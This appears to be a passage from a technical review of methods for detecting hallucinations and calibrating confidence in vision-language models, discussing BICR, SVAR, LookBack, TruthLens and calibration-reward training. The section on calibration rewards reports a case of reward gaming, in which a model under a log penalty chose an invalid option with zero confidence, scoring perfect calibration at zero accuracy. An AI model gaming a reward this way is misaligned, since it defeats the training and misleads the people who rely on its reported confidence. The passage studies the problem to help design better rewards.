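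It is unclear how much depends on the image being black. The researchers tried alternatives on only one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, and its AUROC fell from 80.1% with black to 67.8% with white, 70.4% with random noise and 70.1% with a very heavy blur. These are all well below the 77.2% that P(I Know) reached without any altered image, so the wrong choice seems to lower performance considerably, though the drop may be partly a scoring error. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, fell from 0.90 to between 0.51 and 0.54, while random confidence should get about 0.69 because Qwen answered 69% of the questions correctly. A score can't easily be so far below random on one measure and well above it on the other unless the two runs treated different answers as the ones to find.

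BICR has two further limits, both acknowledged in its paper. It requires the model's hidden states, so it works with open models but not with closed ones that companies offer only through an interface. Nearly all the evidence is also about short answers. The researchers capped answers at 64 tokens, and only the 60 questions from LLaVA-in-the-Wild are open-ended.

### Scoring an answer or rewriting it

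A developer can also use an altered image to correct the answer directly. At each step of generating the answer, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares the model's output for the real image with its output for a distorted one, and favours words that the real image makes more likely. VCD changes the answer but does not give a measure of confidence.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on POPE with LLaVA-1.5 7B, which got 1,175 of about 9,000 questions wrong. VCD corrected 34.4% of these errors but turned 761 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy fell by about four points. BICR flagged 36.8% of the errors at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the right answers.

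BICR and VCD were close as error detectors, although the researchers present this as a clear win for BICR. The 761 right answers that VCD spoiled are also nearly 10% of all the right answers, so VCD found almost as many errors as BICR for about the same number of false alarms. BICR's real advantage is that a false alarm leaves the answer unchanged, so a person can still look at the picture and accept it.

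### Dependence on the image and correctness

A model can misread an image that it relies on. Suppose it reads the number on a bus as 38 when it is 33. Replacing the image with a black one removes the evidence for "38", so the model's probabilities change sharply and the KL divergence is high. The removal test correctly shows that the answer depends on the image, even though the answer is wrong.

A model can also answer correctly without using the image, for example when asked how many legs an ordinary dog has. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how common such answers are by replacing each image with one drawn at random from the training images of the seven sources. The first token of the answer stayed the same for 30% of the questions with Gemma 3 and for 63% with DeepSeek-VL2.

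These unchanged answers were more accurate than the others in the two models for which the researchers give figures. Qwen3-VL 8B was right on 73.5% of the questions where the first token stayed the same and on 65.9% of those where it changed. For Gemma 3, the figures were 71.1% and 59.0%. A grounding check that treated dependence on the image as proof of correctness, and so rejected every unchanged answer, would therefore reduce Qwen's accuracy from 68.7% to 65.9% and discard more than a third of its answers.

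An answer that stays the same when a random image replaces the original doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. If the question is whether there is a truck and the original has none, the replacement probably has none either, so a model that uses the image will often answer "no" to both. A short answer such as "two" may also happen to be right for both images.

Dependence on the image is more useful as one input to a confidence score trained on right and wrong answers, which is how BICR uses it. The most relevant test is on confident errors. The researchers selected wrong answers whose first token stayed the same when the image was replaced and had a probability above 0.8. The table gives the average confidence that each probe assigned to these answers.

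| Model | Confident errors | P(I Know) | BICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2,299 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 1,121 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 3,346 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2,308 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 4,108 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

BICR gave these errors lower confidence in every model. However, this comparison contains only wrong answers, so a probe that lowered its confidence in everything would also do well. BICR does tend to give lower confidence, averaging 0.69 across all of Qwen's unchanged answers, right and wrong, while P(I Know) averaged 0.81. Qwen's accuracy on those answers was 73.5%, so BICR's average confidence was slightly too low and P(I Know)'s was too high.

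AUROC on all the unchanged answers is a better test because lowering every confidence equally would not improve it. BICR was ahead by one to three points in four of the five models and slightly behind in Gemma 3. The black image therefore seems to help the probe distinguish harmless from harmful use of the prior, but only a little.

### Grounding scores in sign-language translation

In sign-language translation, a model can rarely guess the right answer without the video, because the video contains the sentence to translate. A translation's dependence on the video should therefore be a better guide to its correctness than an answer's dependence on the image is for questions about photographs.

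Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, tested this on German and Chinese sign language using two translation systems. One learned from glosses, which are written labels for individual signs, and the other learned only from videos paired with translated sentences. Their work is separate from BICR, despite the similar title.

The researchers compute the probability of each word three times, with the same preceding words but with the true video, no video, or a video of a different sentence. Their main signal is the advantage that the true video gives to the chosen word $y_t$:

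$$s_t = \log p_{true}(y_t) - \log \max\{p_{none}(y_t),\; p_{other}(y_t)\}$$

If "snow" has a probability of 0.80 with the true video, 0.50 with no video and 0.10 with the wrong video, the signal is $\log(0.80/0.50)$, or 0.47. If the probability with no video is 0.78 instead, the signal is only 0.03, which suggests that the model guessed. Dividing by the larger of the two altered-input probabilities keeps a word from looking grounded merely because one altered input made it unlikely. A word such as "and" can be correct even when its signal is near zero.

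The method combines this with related differences in probability and with changes inside the model, including in its attention. A trained formula turns these into a reliability score for each word. The sentence's score is the average score of the least reliable 10% of its words, so that one invented word still lowers it noticeably when most of the others are reliable.

The table compares this grounding score with three uncertainty measures that are computed from the probabilities of the translated text and don't require a second run with an altered video. The figures are AUROC for detecting translations that contain a hallucination.

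| Language and system | Word probability | Perplexity | Entropy | Grounding score | Grounding and text combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with glosses | 0.647 | 0.609 | 0.729 | 0.803 | 0.865 |
| German, with glosses | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.639 | 0.827 | 0.899 |
| Chinese, without glosses | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| German, without glosses | 0.926 | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.918 | 0.940 |

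For the systems trained with glosses, the grounding score was much better than any text measure, and combining it with the text measures was better still. For those trained without glosses, the text measures worked very well, and the grounding score alone did not beat the best of them. This is a little surprising, because Hamidullah and colleagues argue that systems without glosses need visual checks most, having found that these systems hallucinated more and that their internal states changed less when the video was missing. Their errors may have come with enough uncertainty for the text measures to detect.

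The combination had the highest AUROC in all four cases, which is the study's best evidence that grounding adds information. However, the combined score uses three text measures, while the table lists each of them only separately. For the systems without glosses, the combination gained only 0.005 and 0.014 over the best text measure, so combining the text measures alone might have done as well. Combining text measures is unlikely to explain the much larger gains for the systems with glosses.

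The researchers also define hallucination strictly. They count a translation as hallucinated if it contains even one content word that is missing from the reference translation, so a correct synonym can count as an error. Nearly all the Chinese translations seem to contain a hallucination by this rule. Their highest accuracy, 97%, is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that flagged every Chinese translation would probably come close to it.

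Hamidullah and colleagues describe the sentence-level reliability score as a way to rank translations by risk, not as a calibrated probability. A test with damaged videos supports this caution. As they added more noise to the Chinese videos, the average share of hallucinated words rose steadily from 53% to 66%. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.36 at the first step, then rose to 0.39 and ended at 0.36 as the noise increased. After the first drop, the score did not reflect that the translations kept getting worse.

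## Attention and internal representations as signs of image use

The sign-language score and BICR depend on altered inputs, though BICR needs them only during training. Other researchers look for signs of image use in the single ordinary run that produces the answer. Like BICR, their methods need an open model.

In each layer, the model computes a hidden state for every token from that token and the ones before it. Attention weights set how much each token contributes. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The weights in each set add up to 1, so researchers can compute the share that goes to the image tokens. Researchers can also compare hidden states. If the state for the word "bus" closely resembles the state for some patch of the image, the patch may well show a bus.

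### Attention in the middle layers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how much attention the model pays to the image when it names an object. For the token $y_k$, the visual attention ratio in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ is

$$VAR^{(\ell,h)}(y_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_k^{(\ell,h)}(i)$$

where $A_k^{(\ell,h)}(i)$ is the attention weight on image token $i$ and $n$ is the number of image tokens. Their score, SVAR, averages this over the $H$ heads and adds up layers 5 to 18:

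$$SVAR_{5-18}(y_k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \sum_{h=1}^{H} VAR^{(\ell,h)}(y_k)$$

If a quarter of the attention goes to the image in each of these 14 layers, the score is 3.5.

The researchers had LLaVA-1.5 7B describe 2,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset with labelled objects. The descriptions mentioned 4,397 objects that were present and 1,842 that were not. SVAR separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.74, about nine points higher than an earlier score based on hidden states. SVAR is useful but misses many errors. This result may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the researchers chose which layers to use and tested the score on the same photographs.

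Some of SVAR's signal may come from an object's position in the description. As the text grows, attention is spread over more tokens, so the image's share may fall. Hallucinations also become more common. In a separate test, 8.0% of the objects LLaVA mentioned were hallucinated when descriptions were limited to 64 tokens, and 15.5% when they were limited to 128. A score that counted the words before each object might therefore detect some hallucinations. Comparing objects at similar positions would show how much SVAR adds to position alone.

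Jiang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the ratio for each head in layers 5 to 18. Its AUROC was 0.90, so the pattern across heads is much more informative than the total. However, the classifier needs labelled objects for training, while SVAR needs them only to set a threshold. The tests measured how well both methods separate real from hallucinated objects, but did not cover calibration.

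### Matching the answer to a patch of the image

Attention shows how much the model uses the image, but high total attention doesn't show whether the image supports the word. The logit lens tests this more directly. It passes an image patch's hidden state through the model's final output step, which normally produces the next word's probabilities, and checks whether the object's name gets a high probability.

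*Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh et al., 2025) points out that checking answers with the logit lens works poorly when the answer depends on context. For example, if a model is asked the colour of someone's hair and answers "green" when only the jacket is green, the answer passes the check because the logit lens detects "green" in the image.

Their method, ContextualLens, uses the answer's own hidden states, which also reflect the question. It averages the states of the answer's tokens at one middle layer, $l_T$, and compares the result with the state of each patch $p_j$ at another layer, $l_I$. The confidence is the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

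$$Conf = \max_j \; \cos\left(\bar{h}_{ans}^{\,(l_T)},\; h_{p_j}^{\,(l_I)}\right)$$

The researchers tested it on short answers from two open models, using seven types of question with 250 test examples each. They report average precision, which, like AUROC, measures how well a score ranks examples. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5, but its average precision equals the share of examples in the target class, so the figures are hard to interpret without the random column. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL 7B.

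| Question type | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

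ContextualLens was clearly better than the logit lens, but whether it beat the model's own output probability depended on the model. Averaged over the seven types, ContextualLens scored 0.778 for Qwen2-VL, compared with 0.745 for the output probability. For InternLM-XComposer2-VL 7B, the output probability was slightly ahead, at 0.795 compared with 0.781. The output probability was that of the most probable token in the answer, which isn't an especially demanding baseline.

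Counting was the method's clearest weakness, because no single image patch looks like "three". For one photograph of people, it scored the answer "3" at 0.891 and "2" at 0.892.

Phukan and colleagues chose the two layers using 250 labelled examples of each question type. When they chose InternLM's layers for each type using only examples of the other types, average precision changed by less than 0.03, so a developer may not need labels for every kind of question. They did not test whether the similarities work as probabilities.

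The same comparison can locate the evidence. The method averages the patch states inside every possible box and picks the box that best matches the answer. On two datasets of questions with marked evidence, these boxes were often more precise than regions found patch by patch, though they covered less of the marked area. A user can quickly check whether the box contains the right object, but the box doesn't show whether the answer depended on that part of the image.

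### LookBack

*LookBack* (Cho, Kim et al., 2026) combines attention with token probability. The researchers first tested Self-Certainty, a confidence score that measures how sharply a model prefers some next tokens over others. Two models each wrote 25 candidate answers per question, and the researchers scored the candidates with and without the image. The same candidate scored highest both times in 36–64% of cases, compared with 4% by chance. Much of the score therefore doesn't depend on the image, but the researchers go too far when they conclude that removing the image barely changes the choice, since it changed in at least 36% of cases.

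Their visual lookback score, $A_t$, is the share of attention that token $t$ pays to the image, averaged over all layers and heads. They combine it with the token's probability $p_t$:

$$u_t = \log p_t + \alpha \log A_t$$

The score of the whole answer is a weighted average in which tokens with more attention to the image count more:

$$S = \frac{\sum_t A_t^{\lambda} \, u_t}{\sum_t A_t^{\lambda}}$$

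Suppose one word has a probability of 0.9 and 5% of its attention on the image, while another has a probability of 0.6 and 20% of its attention on the image. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used for Qwen2.5-VL, their scores are −1.60 and −1.32, so the less probable word scores higher. With $\lambda = 1.25$, it also gets nearly six times the weight.

The researchers used the score to pick one answer from 5 or 25 candidates on four benchmarks. The table gives the average result on a scale from 0 to 100. VAUQ is a rival method that masks part of the model's attention to the image and measures how uncertain the output becomes.

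| Model | Random choice | Self-Certainty | VAUQ | LookBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 60.2 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 67.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3 8B | 69.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

LookBack had the best average for every model, but the gains were modest. It closed only 13–15% of the gap between choosing randomly and always picking the best of the 25 candidates, which would have given averages of 90–93. That ceiling is somewhat unrealistic, since 25 guesses at a yes/no question will usually include the right answer. Using the same $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ for all three models lowered the overall average by only 0.19 points, so the method doesn't depend much on careful tuning.

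Another test shows that the score depends on what is in the image. The researchers kept LLaVA's 25 candidates but scored them with a random image instead of the original. On VQAv2, LookBack's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 59.5%, slightly below random choice, while Self-Certainty's fell from 65.7% to 63.1%. The random image could affect both $p_t$ and $A_t$, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop comes from attention.

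Cho and colleagues report neither AUROC nor ECE. Their experiments compare answers to the same question, but confidence scores must also be comparable across different questions. A score can work well for picking the best of 25 answers and still give no sign that all 25 are wrong.

### Training a readout of the hidden states

Hidden states can contain information about errors that is largely missing from the output probabilities. In *TruthLens*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear method could clearly separate real from hallucinated objects using the last layer's hidden states, while token probabilities separated them much less well.

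They therefore fine-tuned the model to express this difference through a special token that it almost never writes, such as the marker for an unknown word. Just before the model names an object, they read the probability $\pi$ of this token and compute

$$S = \log \pi - c_{ref}$$

with $c_{ref} = -28$. Training pushes $0.1 \times S$ towards 1 for real objects and 0 for hallucinated ones. This corresponds to a probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for a real object and $7 \times 10^{-13}$ for a hallucinated one. Both are so small that the token should almost never appear in the answer. A second term in the training keeps the model's other outputs close to what they were.

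Wu and colleagues used 4,000 COCO images for training and tested five open models on COCO and Object365, which has 365 object categories compared with COCO's 80. They report that TruthLens had the highest AUROC for every model on both datasets, and beat the previous best method by more than 17% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on COCO. Unlike SVAR, TruthLens requires labelled objects and changes the model's weights, so the two methods are not directly interchangeable.

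Other classifiers, like BICR's probe, give their score before the model starts to answer. *HALP* (2026) reports that such classifiers predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.93. The most informative layer differed between models, so a developer would have to search for it again with each new model.

None of this shows that the model used the image. TruthLens learns from labels that say whether an object is present, and it may use any clue in the hidden state that predicts them, including how often such objects appear in similar scenes. Even a measured mismatch between the hidden state and the image may not be specific to the image. *ROT* (2026) found that when LLaVA-1.5 7B hallucinated an object, the hidden state was less similar to both the visual context and the text. This suggests that low similarity is more a general sign of error than a sign that the model ignored the image.

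### Whether attention shows use of the image

Attention to a region may not show that the region determined the answer. A model may attend to a region but draw little useful information from it. It may also use the image while attending to it only weakly, because the hidden states of earlier words already carry visual information. After writing "a red double-decker", for example, the model may be able to write "bus" without attending to the image again.

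Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Global Scores* that a total score for the whole image can also mislead, because a hallucinated word can have weak links to many parts of the image that add up to a high score. They propose checking individual patches instead, since a real object should have a strong link to one region.

Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence that attention matters. They strengthened LLaVA's attention to the image, especially to regions that several heads attended to, in one range of layers at a time. The table shows the effect on 500 descriptions alongside the AUROC of a classifier trained on the unaltered attention in the same layers.

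| Layers | AUROC of the classifier | Descriptions with a hallucination after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.896 | 31.0% |
| 5–18 | 0.902 | 25.0% |
| 19–26 | 0.873 | 53.4% |
| 27–31 | 0.843 | 53.4% |

When attention was not strengthened, 53.0% of the descriptions contained a hallucination. Strengthening attention in the first 19 layers therefore affected what the model wrote, which is better evidence than a correlation. But attention in layers 19–26 predicted hallucinations almost as well, and strengthening it there didn't reduce them. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that the attention used for the prediction influences the answer.

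With the improvement in layers 5–18, a much larger share of the mentioned objects was real, but the F1 score, which combines this accuracy with coverage, stayed almost the same (76.7 before and 76.1 after). Coverage must therefore have fallen, from about 70% to 64% of the objects present if the published measures use the same counts. Some of the improvement probably came from more cautious descriptions.

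Some papers call this kind of change "attention calibration", which is unrelated to matching confidence to accuracy. Confidence-Aware Attention Calibration (CAAC), a 2025 method, balances attention across the image tokens and uses the model's confidence to decide how much to strengthen attention to the image. Its developers report fewer hallucinations, particularly in long answers, but this result does not measure the accuracy of a confidence score.

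The most direct test masks the region the model attends to. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that real and hallucinated objects received equally strong attention in the middle-to-late layers. When the researchers masked the attended region, some hallucinations disappeared. These came from regions that looked like the object, as when a model mistakes a cushion for a cat. Other hallucinations persisted, which the researchers attribute to objects usually appearing together, such as a fork and a plate.

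This result supports the objection. When the hallucination persisted, the region was not necessary for the answer, despite receiving strong attention. In the cases where it disappeared, the answer did depend on the region but was still wrong. The model may still have used other parts of the image in the persistent cases, for example by seeing the plate and inferring the fork.

The finding about equal attention seems to contradict SVAR, possibly because the two studies emphasise different layers. Total attention may differ in layers 5–18 and become similar later. *Same Attention, Different Truths* also found that the logit lens could recover the object's name from the attended region when the object was real but not when it was hallucinated. Checking what a region contains therefore seems more promising than measuring attention alone.

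A model can attend to the right objects and still make errors about how they relate. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, the question was whether some stuffed animals were bigger than a baby. The answer LookBack chose had high attention scores on the animals, the baby and the comparison word, but the comparison was wrong.

### Turning the scores into probabilities

None of the raw scores is a probability. SVAR can exceed 1, LookBack's score is negative, and a cosine similarity of 0.89 doesn't mean an 89% chance of being right. To turn a score into a probability, a developer would have to fit a curve to labelled answers, as in Platt scaling, and then measure calibration on other answers.

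The curve may not transfer to another model or even to another image size. Cho and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5 always uses 576 image tokens, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 can use more than 2,000 for a large image, and that more image tokens tend to raise $A_t$. A curve fitted on small photographs could therefore assign higher confidence to large ones even when they are no easier for the model to interpret.

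TruthLens's scaled score looks closer to a probability because training pushes it towards 0 or 1 with a squared error, like the Brier score. However, Wu and colleagues weighted real and hallucinated objects equally in training, although real ones are usually more common. If 70% of the objects a model mentions are real, as in Jiang and colleagues' sample, and the training worked perfectly, an object with a scaled score of 0.8 has about a 90% chance of being real.

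Even methods that use almost no labelled answers still need some. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, studied models that answer by writing the coordinates of a box. They trained a linear map to predict each model's own box from its hidden state just before it writes, and treated a mismatch between the two boxes as a warning. When a person reviewed the most suspicious fifth of the answers, adding this signal raised the share of wrong-object boxes caught from 50.5% to 60.7%. The share of all errors caught rose only from 51.8% to 52.4%. The map can be fitted without knowing the correct boxes, but Cui and colleagues note that a threshold with a guaranteed error rate still requires labelled examples.

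## Training a model to state how sure it is of what it sees

Most of the checks so far need something besides the answer, such as a second vision model, an altered image or access to hidden states. A developer can instead use labelled questions to train the model to state its confidence more accurately. The user then gets the stated confidence along with the answer and doesn't have to run anything else.

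The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a formula gives each answer a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. Models that reason step by step often learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns the same reward as a sound answer, and a confident error earns the same as a hesitant one.

### A reward for right answers and accurate confidence

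Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward for text models. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer $y$ and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y^*$ as the correct answer, the reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[y = y^*] - (q - \mathbf{1}[y = y^*])^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right:

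| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

The average score is highest, at $p^2$, when the stated confidence equals the real chance $p$ that the answer is correct. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, a model never gains by swapping an answer for one that is less likely to be correct.

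A harsher penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. Suppose the penalty is $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 0.6 then earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy task where the model had to choose a numbered option. With the log penalty, it nearly always chose option −1, which was not valid, and stated a confidence of zero. Its ECE was a perfect 0.00, but its accuracy was 0%. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02.

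*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this difference to the squared penalty's upper limit of 1. The penalty's weight also matters. If the squared penalty were doubled, the average reward at the best confidence would be $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. On hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer would again get a higher average reward.

### Separate confidence for perception and reasoning

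*VL-Calibration*, which Wenyi Xiao, Xinchi Xu and Leilei Gan presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, adapts RLCR to images. The model first describes what it sees and then reasons from the description. It gives each part a confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1 and combine with a harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2 \, c_{vis} \, c_{reas}}{c_{vis} + c_{reas}}$$

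The combined confidence is the harmonic mean of the model's confidence in its reading of an image and its confidence in its reasoning, so the lower value has more influence. If the model gives its reading of a diagram 0.1 and its reasoning 1.0, the combined confidence is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. Training with the harmonic mean gave a modestly lower expected calibration error, 0.098 compared with 0.145 for an ordinary average.

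The researchers can train the combined confidence on whether the answer was right, but they have no such labels for the description. Having Gemini 3 Pro judge every description would have cost 3 cents per description, or $43,200 for one training run, so they compute a substitute for these labels from the model's own behaviour.

### The visual certainty score

The stand-in combines two quantities, both averaged over the words of the description. The first is the KL divergence $D_{KL}$ between the model's word probabilities with the original image and with a version that hides 80% of it at random. A high value means that the description depends on the image. The second is the entropy $H$ of the word probabilities with the original image, which is low when the model strongly prefers one word at each step. The visual certainty score is

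$$S = \log D_{KL} - \log H$$

The researchers add a tiny constant inside each logarithm to avoid taking the log of zero. A description with a divergence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.25 has an $S$ of 0.69, and one with a divergence of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.4 has an $S$ of −1.39. The researchers standardise the scores within each batch of training examples and then map them to the range from 0 to 1. In a batch with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, these two descriptions would get targets of 0.67 and 0.20.

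With $\tilde{S}$ as the target and $r$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the full reward is

$$R = r - 2(\Phi - r)^2 - 0.4(c_{vis} - \tilde{S})^2$$

This reward doubles the squared penalty, so it loses RLCR's guarantee that a more accurate answer always gets a higher reward. The model still did not learn to favor wrong answers, since its accuracy rose on every benchmark.

A more serious weakness is that the target is relative. The targets in each batch average roughly 0.5 however many of the descriptions are right, so they can teach the model which descriptions deserve more confidence, but not how much confidence each deserves. The model has to learn the right level from the reward for the combined confidence. The target also doesn't depend on whether the description is correct, so a clear but wrong reading, like the misread bus number, would still get a high target.

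Still, the score is a fairly good guide. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 descriptions, and the score separated the correct ones from the incorrect with an AUROC of 0.746, higher than six other measures, including semantic entropy and the score from VL-Uncertainty.

The researchers also use this score to adjust how training corrects below-average responses. When a response earns less than the average of the eight responses to its question, training makes its words less likely. This correction is up to 10% stronger for words in the description with low visual certainty and up to 10% weaker for those with high certainty.

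### Results on thirteen benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 12,000 questions, which took about 240 hours on H200 chips. Computing the divergence lengthened each training step by about 12%. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter version and compared both with RLCR, the strongest earlier method they re-implemented. The averages over thirteen benchmarks were as follows.

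| Model | Measure | Untrained | Best earlier method | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| | AUROC | 0.524 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| | ECE | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Accuracy | 61.0% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| | AUROC | 0.553 | 0.670 | 0.764 |
| | ECE | 0.401 | 0.171 | 0.071 |

(The paper's text gives the untrained 8B model an ECE of 0.204, but the thirteen individual results do average 0.401.)

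The comparison with the untrained models overstates how much the method improves confidence estimates. The 4B model's accuracy rose by 21 points, and for an overconfident model this alone would lower ECE by 0.21, about two-thirds of the total drop. Some of the untrained models' results are also hard to explain. A model that is overconfident throughout can't have an ECE above its error rate, but the untrained 8B model does on six benchmarks. On CLEVR, a counting test, its error rate was 9% and its ECE was 0.332. The model may have stated low confidence for many right answers, or the scoring may have counted missing confidence values as low ones.

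RLCR is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same questions as VL-Calibration and reached nearly the same accuracy. In the 4B model, VL-Calibration still had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.098 versus 0.167), and its AUROC was seven points higher. In InternVL3.5 4B, VL-Calibration had an ECE of 0.103 versus 0.209 for RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.701 versus 0.649.

Results vary a lot between benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model's ECE was 0.335, almost the same as the best earlier method's 0.340. On CLEVR, the untrained 4B model was close to the constant-confidence trap, with an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.517. Training raised the ECE slightly, to 0.035, and the AUROC to 0.797.

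### What the image test adds

The researchers also trained the 4B model with parts of the method removed, which helps to separate the effect of grounding from the rest.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from the altered image only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
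| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, with stronger and weaker corrections | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for two confidence scores had almost no effect until training gave the visual score its own target. A target based on entropy, which needs no altered image, lowered ECE to 0.119. Adding a test with an altered image raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751 but left ECE almost unchanged at 0.121. The test therefore made the scores better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but did not improve calibration.

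The gain of 2.8 points is about the same size as BICR's gain from its black image. It is somewhat uncertain because the five repeated runs that *VL-Calibration* reports vary the answers of a trained model but not the training, and separate training runs with the same settings might differ by more. Training with entropy alone tended to make the model's choice of words almost fixed, while training with the image test alone made it more random, so part of the benefit of combining them may come from steadier training.

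The results depended heavily on the size of the alteration. With 20% of the image hidden, AUROC was 0.688 and ECE was 0.188, both worse than with entropy alone. Hiding the whole image gave 0.722 and 0.142. A blur (0.758 and 0.105) and random noise (0.749 and 0.110) gave results close to those from hiding 80%. A partly hidden image may work better than an empty one because the model still has something to describe, so the comparison reflects the missing details.

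### Confidence when the image is missing

For a more direct test, the researchers removed the images from mathematics questions in DynaMath. The questions can't be answered properly without the images, so the model's confidence should fall sharply.

| Model | With the image | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
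| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

This change is large and useful, since the frontier models that Asadi and colleagues tested readily described images they had not been given. RLCR also widened the gap considerably, although its reward does not use the image. Accuracy rewards alone may teach a model that questions about diagrams are hard to answer without the diagram.

A misread image is much harder to notice than a missing one. To study misreadings, Xiao and colleagues marked 1,000 responses by hand. Before training, the model's average visual confidence was 0.91 when its description was right and 0.74 when it was wrong. After training, the averages were 0.79 and 0.36. However, visual hallucinations were still the most common cause of the trained model's wrong answers when its combined confidence was above 0.4.

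### Training on original and noised images

In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to adjust its confidence when an image is damaged. They first added increasing amounts of noise to the parts of images that held the key information. Accuracy fell steeply, while the model's average confidence barely changed.

Their confidence is not a stated number. At each step they take the $k$ most probable tokens, average the negative logarithms of their probabilities, and then average over the whole response. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, so a higher value means a surer model. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its examples treat 15.2 as low confidence and 17.3 as high.)

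In training, the model answers each question with the original image and with a noised copy. If $C$ and $C'$ are the two confidences, and $C_{norm}$ is the first one rescaled, the confidence part of the reward is

$$R_{conf} = \alpha \tanh(\beta(C - C')) + (2r - 1) \, C_{norm}$$

The first term rewards the model for lowering its confidence when the image gets worse. The second adds the model's confidence to the reward when its answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. The model also gets a separate reward for a right answer.

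The results on Math-Vision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, differ sharply between the two terms. The figures are for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

| Image | Confidence change, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.646 → 0.622 | 0.548 → 0.594 |
| Noised | −0.32 → −1.39 | 0.662 → 0.638 | 0.600 → 0.602 |
| Partly covered | −0.24 → −1.13 | 0.662 → 0.651 | 0.539 → 0.563 |
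| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 → −1.29 | 0.650 → 0.642 | 0.552 → 0.573 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 → −0.86 | 0.654 → 0.631 | 0.600 → 0.617 |

When the image was damaged, the model's confidence fell by several times as much as it had before training, including for kinds of damage other than the noise used in training. Its calibration hardly improved. Its ECE was 0.62, which is extremely poor, and its AUROC was 0.594, which is not much better than guessing.

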